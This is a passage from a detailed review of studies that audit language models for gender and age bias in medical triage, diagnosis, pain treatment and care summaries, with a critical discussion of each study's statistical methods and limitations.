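In the last experiment, the prompts stated the patient's sex and asked for five diagnoses. Between 58% and 78% of the male and female lists differed by at least one diagnosis, but the differences were usually small. Tsintsiper and colleagues measured overlap as the number of shared diagnoses divided by the number of distinct diagnoses across both lists. Two lists of five that differ by one diagnosis share four out of six, an overlap of 0.67. The models averaged between 0.66 and 0.78. GPT-4o mini's overlap fell from 0.76 at a temperature of 0.2 to 0.50 at 1.0. The stated sexes did not change with temperature,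 so much of the disagreement at higher temperatures is probably random.

Tsintsiper and colleagues conclude that letting models abstain doesn't remove the differences in diagnosis. Their experiments don't test this, because the prompts that asked for diagnoses always gave the patient's sex and had no option to abstain.

*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* found a gender difference far too large to be noise in how models triaged a patient with blurred vision, morning nausea and a constant headache that had lasted two weeks. At age 25, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the emergency room for 97% of men and 7% of women. The figures were 67% and 7% for GPT-5.4-mini, and 23% and 0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. At age 65, there was no gap in any of the three models.

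The models rated the symptoms as about equally severe for both sexes but tended to explain them differently. For young women they favoured idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure around the brain with no tumour, which is at least five times as common in women as in men. Claude mentioned this condition for all the young men too, but in 29 of 30 runs it also listed a possible tumour or other mass. The study argues that the models settle on a diagnosis that is common in young women and then treat the case as less urgent. This explanation fits Claude and GPT-5.4-mini better than Gemini, which mentioned a possible mass for 26 of the 30 young women but did not recommend the emergency room for any of them.

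The difference in diagnosis may well be warranted, but the difference in urgency is harder to defend, because untreated intracranial hypertension can cause permanent blindness. However, no clinicians reviewed the answers, and many of the "doctor appointment" answers for women called the visit urgent. The study also tested only one case. Thirty repeats show that the result is reliable for this headache, but it may not extend to other symptoms.

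### Pain treatment

Young and Matthews found no comparable effect in their November 2026 audit of pain management, which covered GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and several other model families. No difference between patients was significant after correction across the whole study. Differences in pain ratings between women and men had no consistent direction, whether the prompt stated the patient's sex or gave only a name, though pronouns in the Q-Pain cases still revealed the sex. Young and Matthews also cite an earlier study by an unrelated team, in which the patient's sex made no difference to the pain ratings or opioid choices of GPT-4 and Gemini in 40 real cases.

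Recommendations varied far more between models than between patients. For a White man, Gemma 3 12B recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of responses and Llama 3.2 3B in 93%. A less compressed copy of the same Gemma model, on a different service, recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often. At least in these cases, a hospital's choice of model and settings could affect a patient's treatment much more than the patient's sex would.

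The null result is strongest for pain ratings. It is weaker for opioids because nine of the 17 configurations tested on the Q-Pain cases offered them to White men at least 95% of the time, so other groups could hardly be offered them more often. In a pilot, the vignettes included the patient's own pain score, and two of the four models repeated it every time, so their ratings could not show bias. Young and Matthews removed the score before the main tests.

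### Giving the model a gender

Liu, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare*, varied the gender of the model's persona instead of the patient's gender. Six models each answered 117 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine* as a female persona, a male persona and one of unspecified gender. Each puzzle had five options and a written description of its image.

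The persona rarely affected whether a diagnosis was correct. Depending on the model, the three personas were all right or all wrong in 91% to 97% of cases. This measure misses some changes, since three different wrong answers count as consistent. The models also had to label the patient's gender as relevant or irrelevant to the diagnosis, and the personas agreed less on this. They agreed in more than 90% of cases for GPT-4.1, but in 81% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 59% for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama labeled the patient's gender relevant more often when it answered as a man.

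Liu and colleagues suggest that this inconsistency could lead to different care for women, but they didn't test whether it changed any treatment. Their results matter here mainly because the same models were stable on one kind of question and unstable on another for the same cases.

### Hiding the patient's gender and other remedies

The simplest remedy is to remove the patient's gender from the prompt. This is bound to work in a paired audit because it makes the two versions identical. When Young and Matthews hid the name, age and gender, DeepSeek's ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.00, the value expected if only noise remains. Gemini's ratio was still 1.22, but that figure is based on fewer than 50 flips.

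The change also reduced the models' agreement with the nurses' ratings, which Young and Matthews measured with weighted kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa fell from 0.598 to 0.584 for Gemini, from 0.535 to 0.446 for DeepSeek and from 0.436 to 0.208 for Nemotron. Some of the drop is probably due to the missing age, which matters in triage.

They therefore tried hiding only the name and gender. With age left in, DeepSeek's ratio was 1.25, and they conclude that age, alone or together with the clinical details, accounts for the remaining bias. However, the 1.00 comes from comparing two blinded versions of the same case, while the 1.25 comes from comparing a blinded version with the original answer, which the model gave when the patient's gender was included. The 1.25 may therefore reflect bias in the original answers. Age can't create a gender difference within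 a pair, since both versions give the same age.

Hiding gender is harder with real patients, because other details can hint at it or carry a bias of their own. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tested 32 patient details, each in a positive and a negative wording, and found that they could lead to discriminatory triage. Guerra-Adames and colleagues had a more encouraging result when they retrained their model on the Boston records with all mentions of gender removed. The gap between its average scores for male and female patients shrank from 0.033 to 0.0005 of a level, and its agreement with the nurses didn't fall. Other details in those records apparently contributed little to the gap. This result may not apply to a hospital that hides gender from an off-the-shelf model, because that model has already learned from text that mentions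 gender.

When gender is not stated, a model may also answer as if the patient were a man or a woman. In the headache experiment, Gemini diagnosed intracranial hypertension in 28 of 30 runs for a 38-year-old of unstated gender, compared with all 30 for a woman of that age and only eight for a man. Its answers for unstated gender were therefore much closer to those for women. GPT-5.4-mini's were closer to those for men. It sent every 38-year-old of unstated gender to the emergency room, compared with 93% of men and 73% of women. Hiding gender also removes warranted differences in care, such as a pregnancy test for a young woman with abdominal pain.

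An instruction to ignore demographics had mixed results in EQUITRIAGE. It lowered Gemini's ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 with no loss of agreement, but barely changed DeepSeek's. Flip rates for Mistral and GPT-4.1 Nano roughly tripled or quadrupled. Young and Matthews say the instruction made these two models more sensitive to gender, but the extra flips could be noise because there were no repeat runs under the same instruction.

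Asking the models to reason step by step gave worse results. Agreement with nurses fell for all five, and four of them had flip rates between 47% and 64%. DeepSeek's ratio improved from 2.15 to 1.35, but because it flipped many more answers, its net tilt against women grew from 4.4 to 8.6 points. Gemini put 93% of patients at triage level 1. Young and Matthews think that listing risk factors one by one makes every case look urgent. But a script that misread the longer answers, for instance by taking the first step's number as the triage level, could produce a similar result.

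Earlier evidence suggested that reasoning can narrow gender gaps. In *ChatGPT Exhibits Gender and Racial Biases in Acute Coronary Syndrome Management*, Zhang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT 3.5 whether heart patients needed an angiogram (an X-ray of the heart's arteries) or a stress test. It recommended one of these tests for 88% of women and 99% of men. When it had to explain its reasoning first, the gap closed, mostly because the figure for men fell as the model more often suggested consulting a specialist. The figure for women rose by less than one point. In the 2026 pain audit, switching on built-in reasoning changed how much pain relief some models offered overall, but the only significant change in a gap between groups was in a racial gap.

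### Why some tasks show larger effects

Part of the contrast between exams and triage comes from how auditors report results. Exam audits usually report an accuracy gap, while triage audits often report a flip rate, which is bound to be larger. Measured as a net difference, the tilts of four of the five EQUITRIAGE models were 1.8 points or less, about the same as the gaps in the exam audits. EQUITRIAGE could detect such small tilts because it had thousands of pairs. This leaves DeepSeek's tilt, especially for chest pain, and the headache results unexplained.

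Fixed answer options don't explain the difference well. Triage has fixed options too, and Liu and colleagues' models were less consistent on a yes-or-no question than on one with five options. Exam options may still help because one is clearly best, whereas two neighbouring triage levels can both be reasonable.

The ambiguity of the cases explains more, because the same bias is much easier to see in a borderline case than in an easy one. Suppose that describing the patient as a woman halves the odds that a model recommends a test. If the model would otherwise recommend the test 99% of the time, the rate falls only to 98%, but if it would otherwise recommend it 50% of the time, the rate falls to 33%.

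Zhang and colleagues' results fit this pattern. ChatGPT 3.5 recommended an angiogram or stress test for every man and woman with a clear heart attack. For unstable angina, where the heart is short of blood but the muscle isn't yet damaged, it recommended one of these tests for 96% of men and 61% of women. They attribute the gap to the lack of explicit guidelines for unstable angina, but the model's uncertainty may be a better explanation. In the most severe type of heart attack, ChatGPT recommended a high-dose statin for 59% of men and 26% of women, and 47% of the time when neither gender nor race was stated. These results are too old to describe current models, but they show that a bias can be large in one decision about a patient and absent in another.

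Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because several models in the pain audit were undecided about the opioid dose and still showed no significant difference between women and men. Gender may have a large effect only when it also changes the likely diagnosis. Most of the pain cases had a clear cause, such as a broken bone or cancer. With chest pain or an unexplained headache, a patient's sex is evidence about the cause, and a model can give it too much weight. This would explain why chest pain stood out in EQUITRIAGE, but not why Gemini was also biased against women with injuries, by a ratio of 1.74.

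The model also matters. DeepSeek, Mistral and GPT-4.1 Nano received the same vignettes, and only DeepSeek showed a clear tilt. Newer models aren't necessarily free of the problem, since the three in the headache experiment were more recent than most of those in EQUITRIAGE. No audit described here gave the same cases to the same models as both exam questions and triage decisions, so the effects of task, case and model can't be fully separated.

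Nearly all of these probes use only two gender categories, male and female. MEDEQUALQA and CPV add versions with "they" or with no stated gender, but these leave the patient's gender unknown rather than describe a non-binary person. The results therefore provide almost no evidence on how models answer questions about transgender and non-binary patients.

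## What age probes have found, alone and combined with gender

Most gender probes compare two values, but a patient's age can be any number from zero to over a hundred. Auditors can test only a few ages, and a model's answers may not change steadily between them. A model could give equally good advice to patients of 30 and 70 but worse advice to patients of 50, and auditors who tested only 30 and 70 would miss the difference. Testing a third age helps, but auditors can still miss a sudden change or a dip in quality between the ages they test.

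Testing more ages gives a clearer picture of how a model's responses change with age. Outside medicine, Hong and Choi (2025), in *An exploratory semantic analysis of age-related stereotypes in OpenAI’s GPT 4o model*, had the model describe the personalities of people at nine ages from 10 to 90. A series like that would reveal a trend that reverses in middle age, though not exactly where a threshold falls. Each extra age requires more model calls and adds another comparison to correct for.

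Because age often changes the right answer, an auditor also has to say in advance which changes would be correct.

### DeVisE: the same patients at twenty ages

*DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on notes from 1,001 adults in intensive care at the same Boston hospital as the EQUITRIAGE records. The notes contain only what doctors knew at admission. For the age probe, the team divided the range from 18 to 91 into four bands (18–35, 36–55, 56–75 and 76–91) and drew five ages at random from each. Each patient therefore appears at 20 ages, giving 20,020 age variants, compared with 1,001 gender variants.

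The models predicted whether each patient would die in hospital and which of four ranges the stay in intensive care would fall into, from 24–39 hours up to more than 112 hours. The team converted the second prediction into an expected length of stay:

$$E[\text{stay} \mid x] = \sum_{l} P(l \mid x)\,\mu_l$$

Here $P(l \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to range $l$ for patient $x$, and $\mu_l$ is the average stay in that range. The expected stay reflects changes in probability too small to alter the model's top answer. For example, if stays in the shortest and longest ranges averaged 30 and 200 hours, moving ten percentage points of probability from the shortest to the longest would add 17 hours to the expected stay.

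Age had the largest effect of the three demographic details tested, and models predicted longer stays for older patients. Gender and ethnicity had smaller average effects, although they changed the predicted range in up to 23% of cases. Where gender made a significant difference, most models predicted shorter stays for women.

Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues describe the age result as expected, but they don't compare it with how long patients of each age actually stayed. The oldest patients might have shorter stays if more of them die early or if doctors limit their treatment. The models were also barely able to do the task. On the full notes, they chose the right range for an average of 29% of patients, compared with about 25% for guessing. The result shows which way the predictions move with age, but not whether using age made them more or less accurate.

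Some variants also contain contradictions. One example patient is a 67-year-old woman with advanced lung cancer, a past heart bypass and macular degeneration, an eye disease that mostly affects older people. The youngest variants change her age to between 18 and 35 but keep that whole history. DeVisE includes a second set of notes that list only demographics and vital signs, such as heart rate and blood pressure. These notes avoid the contradiction but leave out most of what a doctor would use.

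### Testing for an expected direction of change

Some edits should change the answer in a known direction. A temperature of 38.5 °C is usually minor in a healthy six-year-old, but a two-week-old with the same temperature needs urgent hospital care. A model fails if its advice stays the same when an auditor changes the age from six years to two weeks. This check differs from a directional test such as McNemar's, which measures whether changes hurt one group more often than another.

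DeVisE applies the idea to vital signs. Each reading gets a severity score from −2 (very low) to +2 (very high), with 0 as normal. The change in severity is:

$$\Delta s = |\text{severity of new reading}| - |\text{severity of original reading}|$$

The prediction passes if the expected stay or the risk of death moves in the same direction as $\Delta s$. For example, raising a patient's heart rate from 89 to 120 takes the score from 0 to 2, so the predicted risk of death should rise. On average, the models' predictions of death moved in the right direction 67% of the time on the full notes and 88% on the shorter notes. A model whose predictions moved at random would be right about half the time when severity changed.

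A second check, monotonicity, tests whether the average prediction rises step by step with severity. A model can pass it even when its initial predictions are very poor. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, passed completely when predicting deaths from the full notes, though only 73% of its individual predictions moved the right way and it was wrong about 72% of patients. Since only 7% died, at least 65% of all patients must have been survivors it predicted would die.

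These scores cover vital signs only. An equivalent rule for age might be that, with everything else equal, the predicted risk of death $f$ should never fall as age rises:

$$f(x, a_2) \ge f(x, a_1) \quad \text{whenever } a_2 > a_1$$

Requiring the predicted risk of death to rise with age is reasonable for adults in intensive care but wrong across a whole lifetime, because newborns are more likely to die than ten-year-olds. The auditor has to set the expected direction of change separately for each question and age range. The rule also needs an upper limit on the change, since a model that predicted death for every patient over 80 could pass it. Bellibatlu and colleagues' registry of acceptable differences also lacks such a limit.

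Expected-direction tests can also catch models that seem fair because they ignore whatever the auditor adds. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, checked for this in children's emergency triage. They added social details that shouldn't affect urgency and, separately, clinical facts that should. When they added that the child was having a seizure, a small Qwen model trained on triage cases raised the urgency in every case, and the version without that training did so in 86%. An age audit could use the same kind of control by mixing age changes that must alter the answer with others that must not.

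### One headache at three ages

*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, by Qi Han Wong, shows how much a gender gap can depend on the patient's age. In this headache experiment, only the last sentence of the patient's message changes, for example to "I'm a 25-year-old woman and this has never happened to me before." The model gives a diagnosis, rates the severity and recommends the emergency room, a doctor's appointment or self-care. Wong used the developers' cheaper models because companies are most likely to build them into symptom checkers.

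The table shows the share of the 30 runs in which each model chose the emergency room. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23.3% | 96.7% | 66.7% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Man, 38 | 33.3% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73.3% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
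| Gap at 25, in points | 23 | 90 | 60 |
| Average gap over the three ages | 19 | 30 | 27 |

Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of gender depends on age, as it does here. The size of the interaction is the gender gap at one age minus the gap at another. For Claude, the gap is 90 points at age 25 and zero at age 65, so the interaction is 90 points.

An audit that tested only 65-year-olds would have found no gender gap in any of the three models. One that tested only 38-year-olds would have found the largest gap in Gemini and none in Claude, even though Claude had the largest gap at age 25. Averaging over the three ages reduces Claude's gap to a third of its size at 25. If one patient in ten were 25 and the rest were 38 or older, Claude's average gap would be 9 points.

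Auditors can avoid this by reporting gender results separately for each age group, as Young and Matthews do in EQUITRIAGE. However, with patients split evenly between two ages, detecting a difference in the gender gap between those ages takes about four times as many runs as detecting an average gender gap of the same size.

The evidence for a gap at 25 is weaker for Gemini than for the other two models. Wong's abstract gives a p-value below 0.001 for all three models, but the results table gives 0.011 for Gemini. That is below the study's threshold of 0.0167, which corrects for three comparisons. However, the study made nine comparisons, and correcting for all of them would lower the threshold to 0.0056. Gemini's gap at 25 would then no longer be significant, but its gap at 38 would be.

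Gender may still have mattered at 65 despite the equal rates. Claude and GPT recommended the emergency room for everyone of that age, so their rates couldn't show any remaining difference. Gemini's rate was 90% for both men and women, but with 30 runs each, the data are compatible with a true gap of up to about 15 points in either direction. Gemini also mentioned a possible tumour or other mass for 29 of the 30 men at 65 but only 22 of the 30 women.

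Age had the largest effect in the table. Claude recommended the emergency room for 7% of women aged 25 and 100% of women aged 38. The experiment tested no ages in between, so it can't show whether the advice changed gradually or jumped at a particular age.

### Whether the diagnosis lowers the urgency

Wong argues that the models settle on idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH) for young women, and that this diagnosis lowers the urgency. Specialists usually manage IIH without admitting the patient to hospital, which could explain why the models chose an appointment. IIH is rare by age 65, and the models turned to other causes for both sexes at that age.

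Gemini's answers fit this well. The more often it diagnosed IIH, the less often it chose the emergency room.

| Patient | Gemini diagnosed IIH | Gemini chose the emergency room |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, 25 or 38 | 100% | 0% |
| Gender not stated, 38 | 93% | 17% |
| Man, 25 | 77% | 23% |
| Man, 38 | 27% | 33% |
| Man or woman, 65 | 0% | 90% |

Disease frequency explains the other two models' results less well. Claude diagnosed IIH in 26 of 30 runs for 38-year-old women, yet recommended the emergency room in all 30. Wong suggests that by 38, the patient's age influences Claude's advice more than the diagnosis does. But 38 is still within the childbearing years, when IIH is most common, so the disease's frequency doesn't easily explain the change.

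GPT-5.4-mini diagnosed IIH in 20 of 30 runs for 25-year-old women and 16 of 30 for men of the same age, a difference of 13 points, compared with 60 points in emergency referrals. It also mentioned a mass for ten of the men and none of the women. If it had sent all ten of those men to the emergency room and treated the other 20 as it treated the women, about 38% of the men would have gone, but 67% did. The recorded diagnoses can therefore account for only about half of the gap in referrals, and gender may also have affected the urgency directly.

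A follow-up experiment could separate the two routes by stating the diagnosis in the prompt and changing only the gender. It could also have the model choose the action before naming a diagnosis. Wong's instructions list the diagnosis first, which may have strengthened the link between the two.

Wong addresses the main objections to the study's conclusions in its list of limitations. The study tested a single set of symptoms, and Wong accepts that chest pain or psychiatric symptoms might give different results, but argues that the symptoms tested need urgent investigation whatever their cause, so the right urgency shouldn't depend on the diagnosis. Wong agrees that IIH is a reasonable diagnosis for a young woman and criticises only its use to lower the urgency. The models also couldn't ask about weight or medicines, which affect how likely IIH is. Wong replies that many real triage tools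 also work from a single message, but concedes that this format may have given gender more influence than it would have in a conversation.

The lack of a clinical standard is a harder objection to answer. Wong acknowledges that without doctors' ratings, nobody can tell whether the rate for men or women is closer to correct, but still calls the lower urgency for women a critical error in the discussion. That may be right, but an appointment could also mean a same-day eye examination, which the three-option scale doesn't distinguish from a routine visit.

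The design of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* would help with both problems. Clinicians used published guidelines to set the correct urgency for 30 scenarios on a four-level scale, which separates a visit within 24 to 48 hours from one within weeks. The study varied patients' race and sex but not their age. Running the headache case at several ages on that scale would show whether young women got slightly or much slower care, and whether doctors would object.

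### Children

There is little evidence on children, and most of it doesn't involve changing a child's age. Aljohani and colleagues varied about 17 social and practical details, including language and housing, in 352 emergency visits, but they didn't vary the child's age or sex.

 

In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how seven models judge the risk of childhood obesity. Most prompts describe two children who differ in one respect, such as a boy and a girl, state that all other conditions are equal, and ask which child is at higher risk. Each comparison appears once with no risk factor and once with the same risk factor for both children, such as poor sleep or obese parents. Counting repeats, they collected 1,638 answers.

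When both children had a risk factor, the models named the child from the low-income household in 40 of 42 comparisons. Six of the seven models named the Black child over the White child in most scenarios, while ChatGPT rated the two equal in all of them. Claude and Qwen always named the rural child over the urban child, while DeepSeek usually named the urban child.

The results for sex were unstable. Adding the same risk factor to both children changed the models' answer in 20 of 42 boy–girl comparisons. All seven models named the girl when both children had an anxiety disorder, although obesity is more common in boys worldwide. Some of the instability may be noise, because each result is the majority answer from only three runs and the study has no instability floor for these comparisons.

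This design also differs from a variant pair because the same question describes both children and prompts the model to choose between them. A model can base its answer on population statistics, which show more obesity in poorer households. The answers show which groups the models associate with obesity, but not whether the models would advise two families differently.

Wang and colleagues set every child's age at ten to rule out differences in development, but they note that sex differences in body fat emerge around puberty. A gap between boys and girls could therefore be larger at 14, and the study would miss it, just as an audit of 65-year-olds would miss the headache result.

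*Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compares age groups using 1,505 real children. ChatGPT 4o chose the right triage level for 73% to 78% of children in every group, while nurses' accuracy was 40% for the youngest and 53% to 57% for the others. But toddlers and teenagers come to hospital with different illnesses, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of age. Similarly, *Benchmarking large language models for personalized, biomarker-based health intervention recommendations* found an apparent age bias that was at least partly due to the different diseases in each age group. None of these studies shows how a model's advice changes when the same symptoms belong to a baby, a toddler or a teenager.

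### Older adults and preventive care

Language models have also been studied less in the care of older people, according to Cheng, Pavon and Sin (2025) in *Application of Large Language Models (LLMs) to Geriatric Practice and Its Evaluation*. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* attributes to Andreadis and colleagues an early finding that GPT recommended urgent care more often to older people. That could be bias or sound medical caution.

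*MedVoiceBias* (2025) tested surgery recommendations from six models that take spoken input, with the patient's age conveyed by the voice. Four models recommended surgery at significantly different rates for different age groups. The largest gap was in Qwen2.5-3B, which recommended it for 85.3% of young patients and 73.5% of elderly ones. When the models reasoned step by step, five of the six showed significant differences, but the average gap shrank from 4.9 to 3.7 percentage points, and the direction of the gap reversed in two models.

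Part of a gap like Qwen's may be warranted. Voices also differ in ways other than age. If a model recognizes an older speaker's words less accurately, its advice could change for that reason alone.

Other studies cover older patients without comparing them to younger ones. *Large language models for late-life depression* found that advice was not urgent enough in 10% of ChatGPT's answers, 16% of Gemini's and 22% of those from the Chinese model Doubao. These errors are serious, but they may be just as common in advice to younger patients.

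*Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* uses questions with a prejudice built in. One is whether to refer patients over 85 with cancer pain to specialists, "considering pain is a natural process with aging". GPT-4o strongly recommended the referral, but it also agreed that pain can be a natural part of ageing. Graders found bias in 33% of answers to such questions across all the groups in the dataset, not only older people. This figure measures how readily a model accepts a prejudiced premise, not whether it treats two patients differently.

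Evidence is thinnest for patients over 75. The headache experiment stops at 65, and DeVisE reports ages 76 to 91 as one band, though a healthy 76-year-old and a frail 91-year-old often need very different care. Models can also omit age when summarising research, before they give any advice. *LLMs Do Not See Age* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on summarising medical studies of children, adults and older adults, and found that the summaries did not reliably preserve the age group. A doctor reading such a summary could apply a result from middle-aged adults to a patient of 90.

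Preventive care is another gap in age testing. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with 137 doctors on which services to prioritise in a visit. The models mostly agreed with the doctors, but gave lifestyle advice high priority much less often in short visits (9% against 38%, for services on which the doctors were divided). The study used only two patients, a woman of 50 and a man of 45, and never changed their ages.

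This omission is surprising, because preventive care has some of the clearest age rules in medicine. US guidelines recommend bowel cancer screening for people aged 45 to 75 at average risk, and leave it to individual judgement from 76 to 85. An auditor could give a model the same healthy patient at 44, 45, 75, 76 and 86 and know in advance where the advice should change. A model would fail if it stopped recommending screening at 70 or still recommended it routinely at 86.

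## What these audits cannot detect even when run well

A paired audit compares two answers from the same model, so it can detect only differences between them. Even if an auditor writes clean variants, confirms that the same answer is right for both patients, and measures the noise, the audit can still miss a bias that affects both answers equally or that the test questions don't elicit.

### When both answers are wrong

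A gender probe finds nothing when a model gives men and women the same biased answer. Suppose a man and a woman each ask how to look after their joints, and the model tells both of them that young people don't get joint disease. That is false, and it could lead a 25-year-old with arthritis to put off seeing a doctor. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* lists a claim like this among its examples of biased output, along with an answer about incontinence that covers only women who have given birth. A man who asks about incontinence would get the same text as a woman, but it would be of little use to him.

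An answer key helps only partly, because if the model picks the same wrong option for both versions of a question, the pair lowers both groups' accuracy equally and adds nothing to the accuracy gap or the flip rate. In Shaier and colleagues' audit, 56 of QAGNN's 60 wrong answers stayed the same when the neutral patient became a woman. If any of those 56 reflected an outdated belief, the audit still counted them as stable.

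Auditors can look for shared mistakes by having people judge each answer separately. For this purpose, *A Toolbox* introduced EquityMedQA, seven sets totaling 4,619 questions designed to draw out biased answers. Physicians, health equity experts and members of the public gave 17,099 ratings, mainly of answers from Med-PaLM 2, an older model, so the rates of bias they found are out of date. Depending on the task, they judged one answer alone, compared two answers to the same question, or compared the answers to two questions that differed in a detail such as the patient's race or sex.

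When raters compared the answers to hand-written question pairs side by side, physicians reported bias in 12.7% of pairs and equity experts in 18.3%. Both groups usually found bias in at least one answer of a pair more often when they judged each answer alone. Part of this gap arises because two separate ratings give two chances to flag bias. But a side-by-side comparison may also draw attention to differences between the answers and away from faults they share.

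Raters who assess answers one at a time can also miss bias. Med-PaLM 2 recommended older kidney function formulas that adjust the result for Black patients, although current guidance favours formulas that leave race out. Most raters reported no bias in that answer. The model also repeated a myth that Black and White patients have skin of different thickness, which only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts flagged. Physicians spent a median of about a minute on each item, which may be too little time to check a formula.

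The result also depends on who rates the answers. When physicians, equity experts and members of the public all rated the same set of 240 questions, physicians reported bias in 7.8% of ratings and equity experts in 22.0%. Members of the public reported bias more often than either group, and younger people reported it more often than older ones. An auditor can check for a known outdated belief without raters. For example, a script can search every answer for the old kidney formula, whichever patient the question describes.

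### Cases too clear to show a bias

McCalla and colleagues tested directly whether clear cases hide bias. They wrote 1,152 vignettes about patients with eating problems, varying gender, race, age group, income, English and location. Each patient description appeared once with clear symptoms and once with ambiguous ones. In the clear version, for example, the patient counts every calorie, has lost a lot of weight and still fears gaining it, which points to anorexia nervosa. They asked ten models to name a single diagnosis for each vignette.

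| Cases | Anorexia nervosa | Major depression | Another diagnosis (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, women and men | almost 100% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Ambiguous, women | 17.5% | 37.4% | 45.1% |
| Ambiguous, men | 29.8% | 49.1% | 21.1% |

Race affected the diagnoses even more. In the ambiguous cases, the models diagnosed depression in 25% of White patients, 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latine patients. An auditor who used only the clear cases would have found almost no difference between these groups.

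In the ambiguous cases, the odds of an anorexia diagnosis for women were 0.43 times the odds for men. The clear cases could not have shown a bias of this size. If the models missed anorexia in 0.1% of men with clear symptoms, they would miss about three diagnoses in the 2,880 clear answers for men. The same odds ratio would then mean about seven missed diagnoses in the 2,880 clear answers for women, and that difference is too small to detect.

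Most exam questions describe fairly clear cases, especially after strict filtering, so a small gap between age or gender groups on MedQA is weak evidence that the gap is also small for patients whose symptoms are hard to interpret.

Some gender difference in the ambiguous cases might be warranted, but the models diagnosed anorexia more often in men, though it is more common in women. Random variation is also an unlikely explanation. McCalla and colleagues reran 192 vignettes on eight of the models at a slightly different temperature, and 97.5% of the diagnoses matched. Half of those vignettes were clear and had little room to change, so the rate of disagreement on the ambiguous ones could be about 5%. But random changes would affect both genders and couldn't easily produce a consistent 12-point gap.

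The average gender gap describes few groups of patients. None of the 720 answers about White women with ambiguous symptoms was depression, but the published rates imply that about half of the answers about White men were. For the other three racial groups combined, the models diagnosed depression at nearly equal rates, about 50% for women and 49% for men. Most models diagnosed anorexia more often in men, but the smaller Llama and Mistral models diagnosed it more often in women. Age had less effect. Adults were somewhat less likely than adolescents to get an anorexia diagnosis, and there was no clear difference between adolescents and young adults.

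The ambiguous cases differ from the clear ones in more than emphasis. In the published example, the patient has had a recent stressful event, is socially withdrawn, has no unusual concerns about body image and denies being preoccupied with food or weight, so depression is a reasonable diagnosis. The experiment therefore shows that the models gave different diagnoses for the same symptoms, but not which patients were misdiagnosed.

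McCalla and colleagues acknowledge that requiring the models to name a single diagnosis probably made the gaps larger. The models were also fairly old, ranging from GPT-3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4, so newer ones may show larger or smaller gaps.

An auditor could make the same comparison with exam questions by weakening the decisive findings one at a time and checking whether a gap appears. *MEDEQUALQA* already has suitable material, since most of its items lack one decisive phrase, but its main results average the complete and shortened cases together.

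### What fixed answers leave out

A multiple-choice audit records only which option the model chose, so it misses the warnings, doses, doubts and assumptions that a written answer would include, all of which can affect a patient's care. Suppose a doctor asks whether to prescribe opioids to a dying patient in severe pain, who is 30 in one version of the question and 90 in the other. If the model answers yes both times, the audit counts the pair as consistent, even if the model's written advice about the 90-year-old would be so hesitant that the doctor might prescribe too little.

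This pair comes from *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, which includes 84 paired scenarios as well as the questions with built-in prejudices. The scenarios vary age, ethnicity and diagnosis, but not gender. Three palliative care physicians graded GPT-4o's written answers from July 2024. In 91% of their judgements, the two questions had the same ideal answer, but in 56% the actual answers differed in content. They reported bias in 26%, most often because an answer could lead to a patient being denied treatment, resources or information.

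That 26% is hard to interpret because the physicians rarely agreed on which pairs were biased. Only 15% of pairs were flagged by at least two of the three physicians, while 57% were flagged by at least one. Three people who each flagged 26% of pairs at random would produce almost the same figures, about 17% and 59%. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

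The evidence on age is weaker still. Judging by the published rates, only 12 pairs seem to have varied age alone. One physician found bias in one of them, another in none and the third in six. The study also had no control pairs with a harmless edit, so some of the differences in content may be ordinary variation. It shows that written answers contain differences a yes-or-no score would miss, but it doesn't reliably measure how many of those differences are bias.

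*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) found more consistent differences in wording. The study used care notes on 617 older people in London, with an average age of 82.5. Llama 3 rewrote each note for the other gender, and a script checked that the sentence lengths matched. Small versions of Llama 3 and Google's Gemma then summarised the original and rewritten notes at six length settings. Llama 3's summaries showed no significant gender difference on any measure, but Gemma's did.

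| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Terms for physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Terms for mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |

In one pair of summaries written from the same facts, the man's listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only a fall and later health complications. Rickman checked whether Gemma was inventing illnesses for men and found only 18 invented medical terms across all the summaries from four models, so the main problem was that Gemma left out women's illnesses. Councils in England allocate care according to need, and a manager who relied on these summaries could underestimate a woman's needs. However, the health terms differed by only 5% to 8%, and Rickman didn't measure whether the summaries changed anyone's care.

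Both models date from 2024, but comparing them is still useful. Llama 3 received the same pairs as Gemma, so the editing process is unlikely to have caused the difference between them. Rickman also dropped one of three automated measures of emotional tone because it scored the original male and female notes differently, even though they differed only in gender. Without that check, the measure's own bias could have been mistaken for Gemma's.

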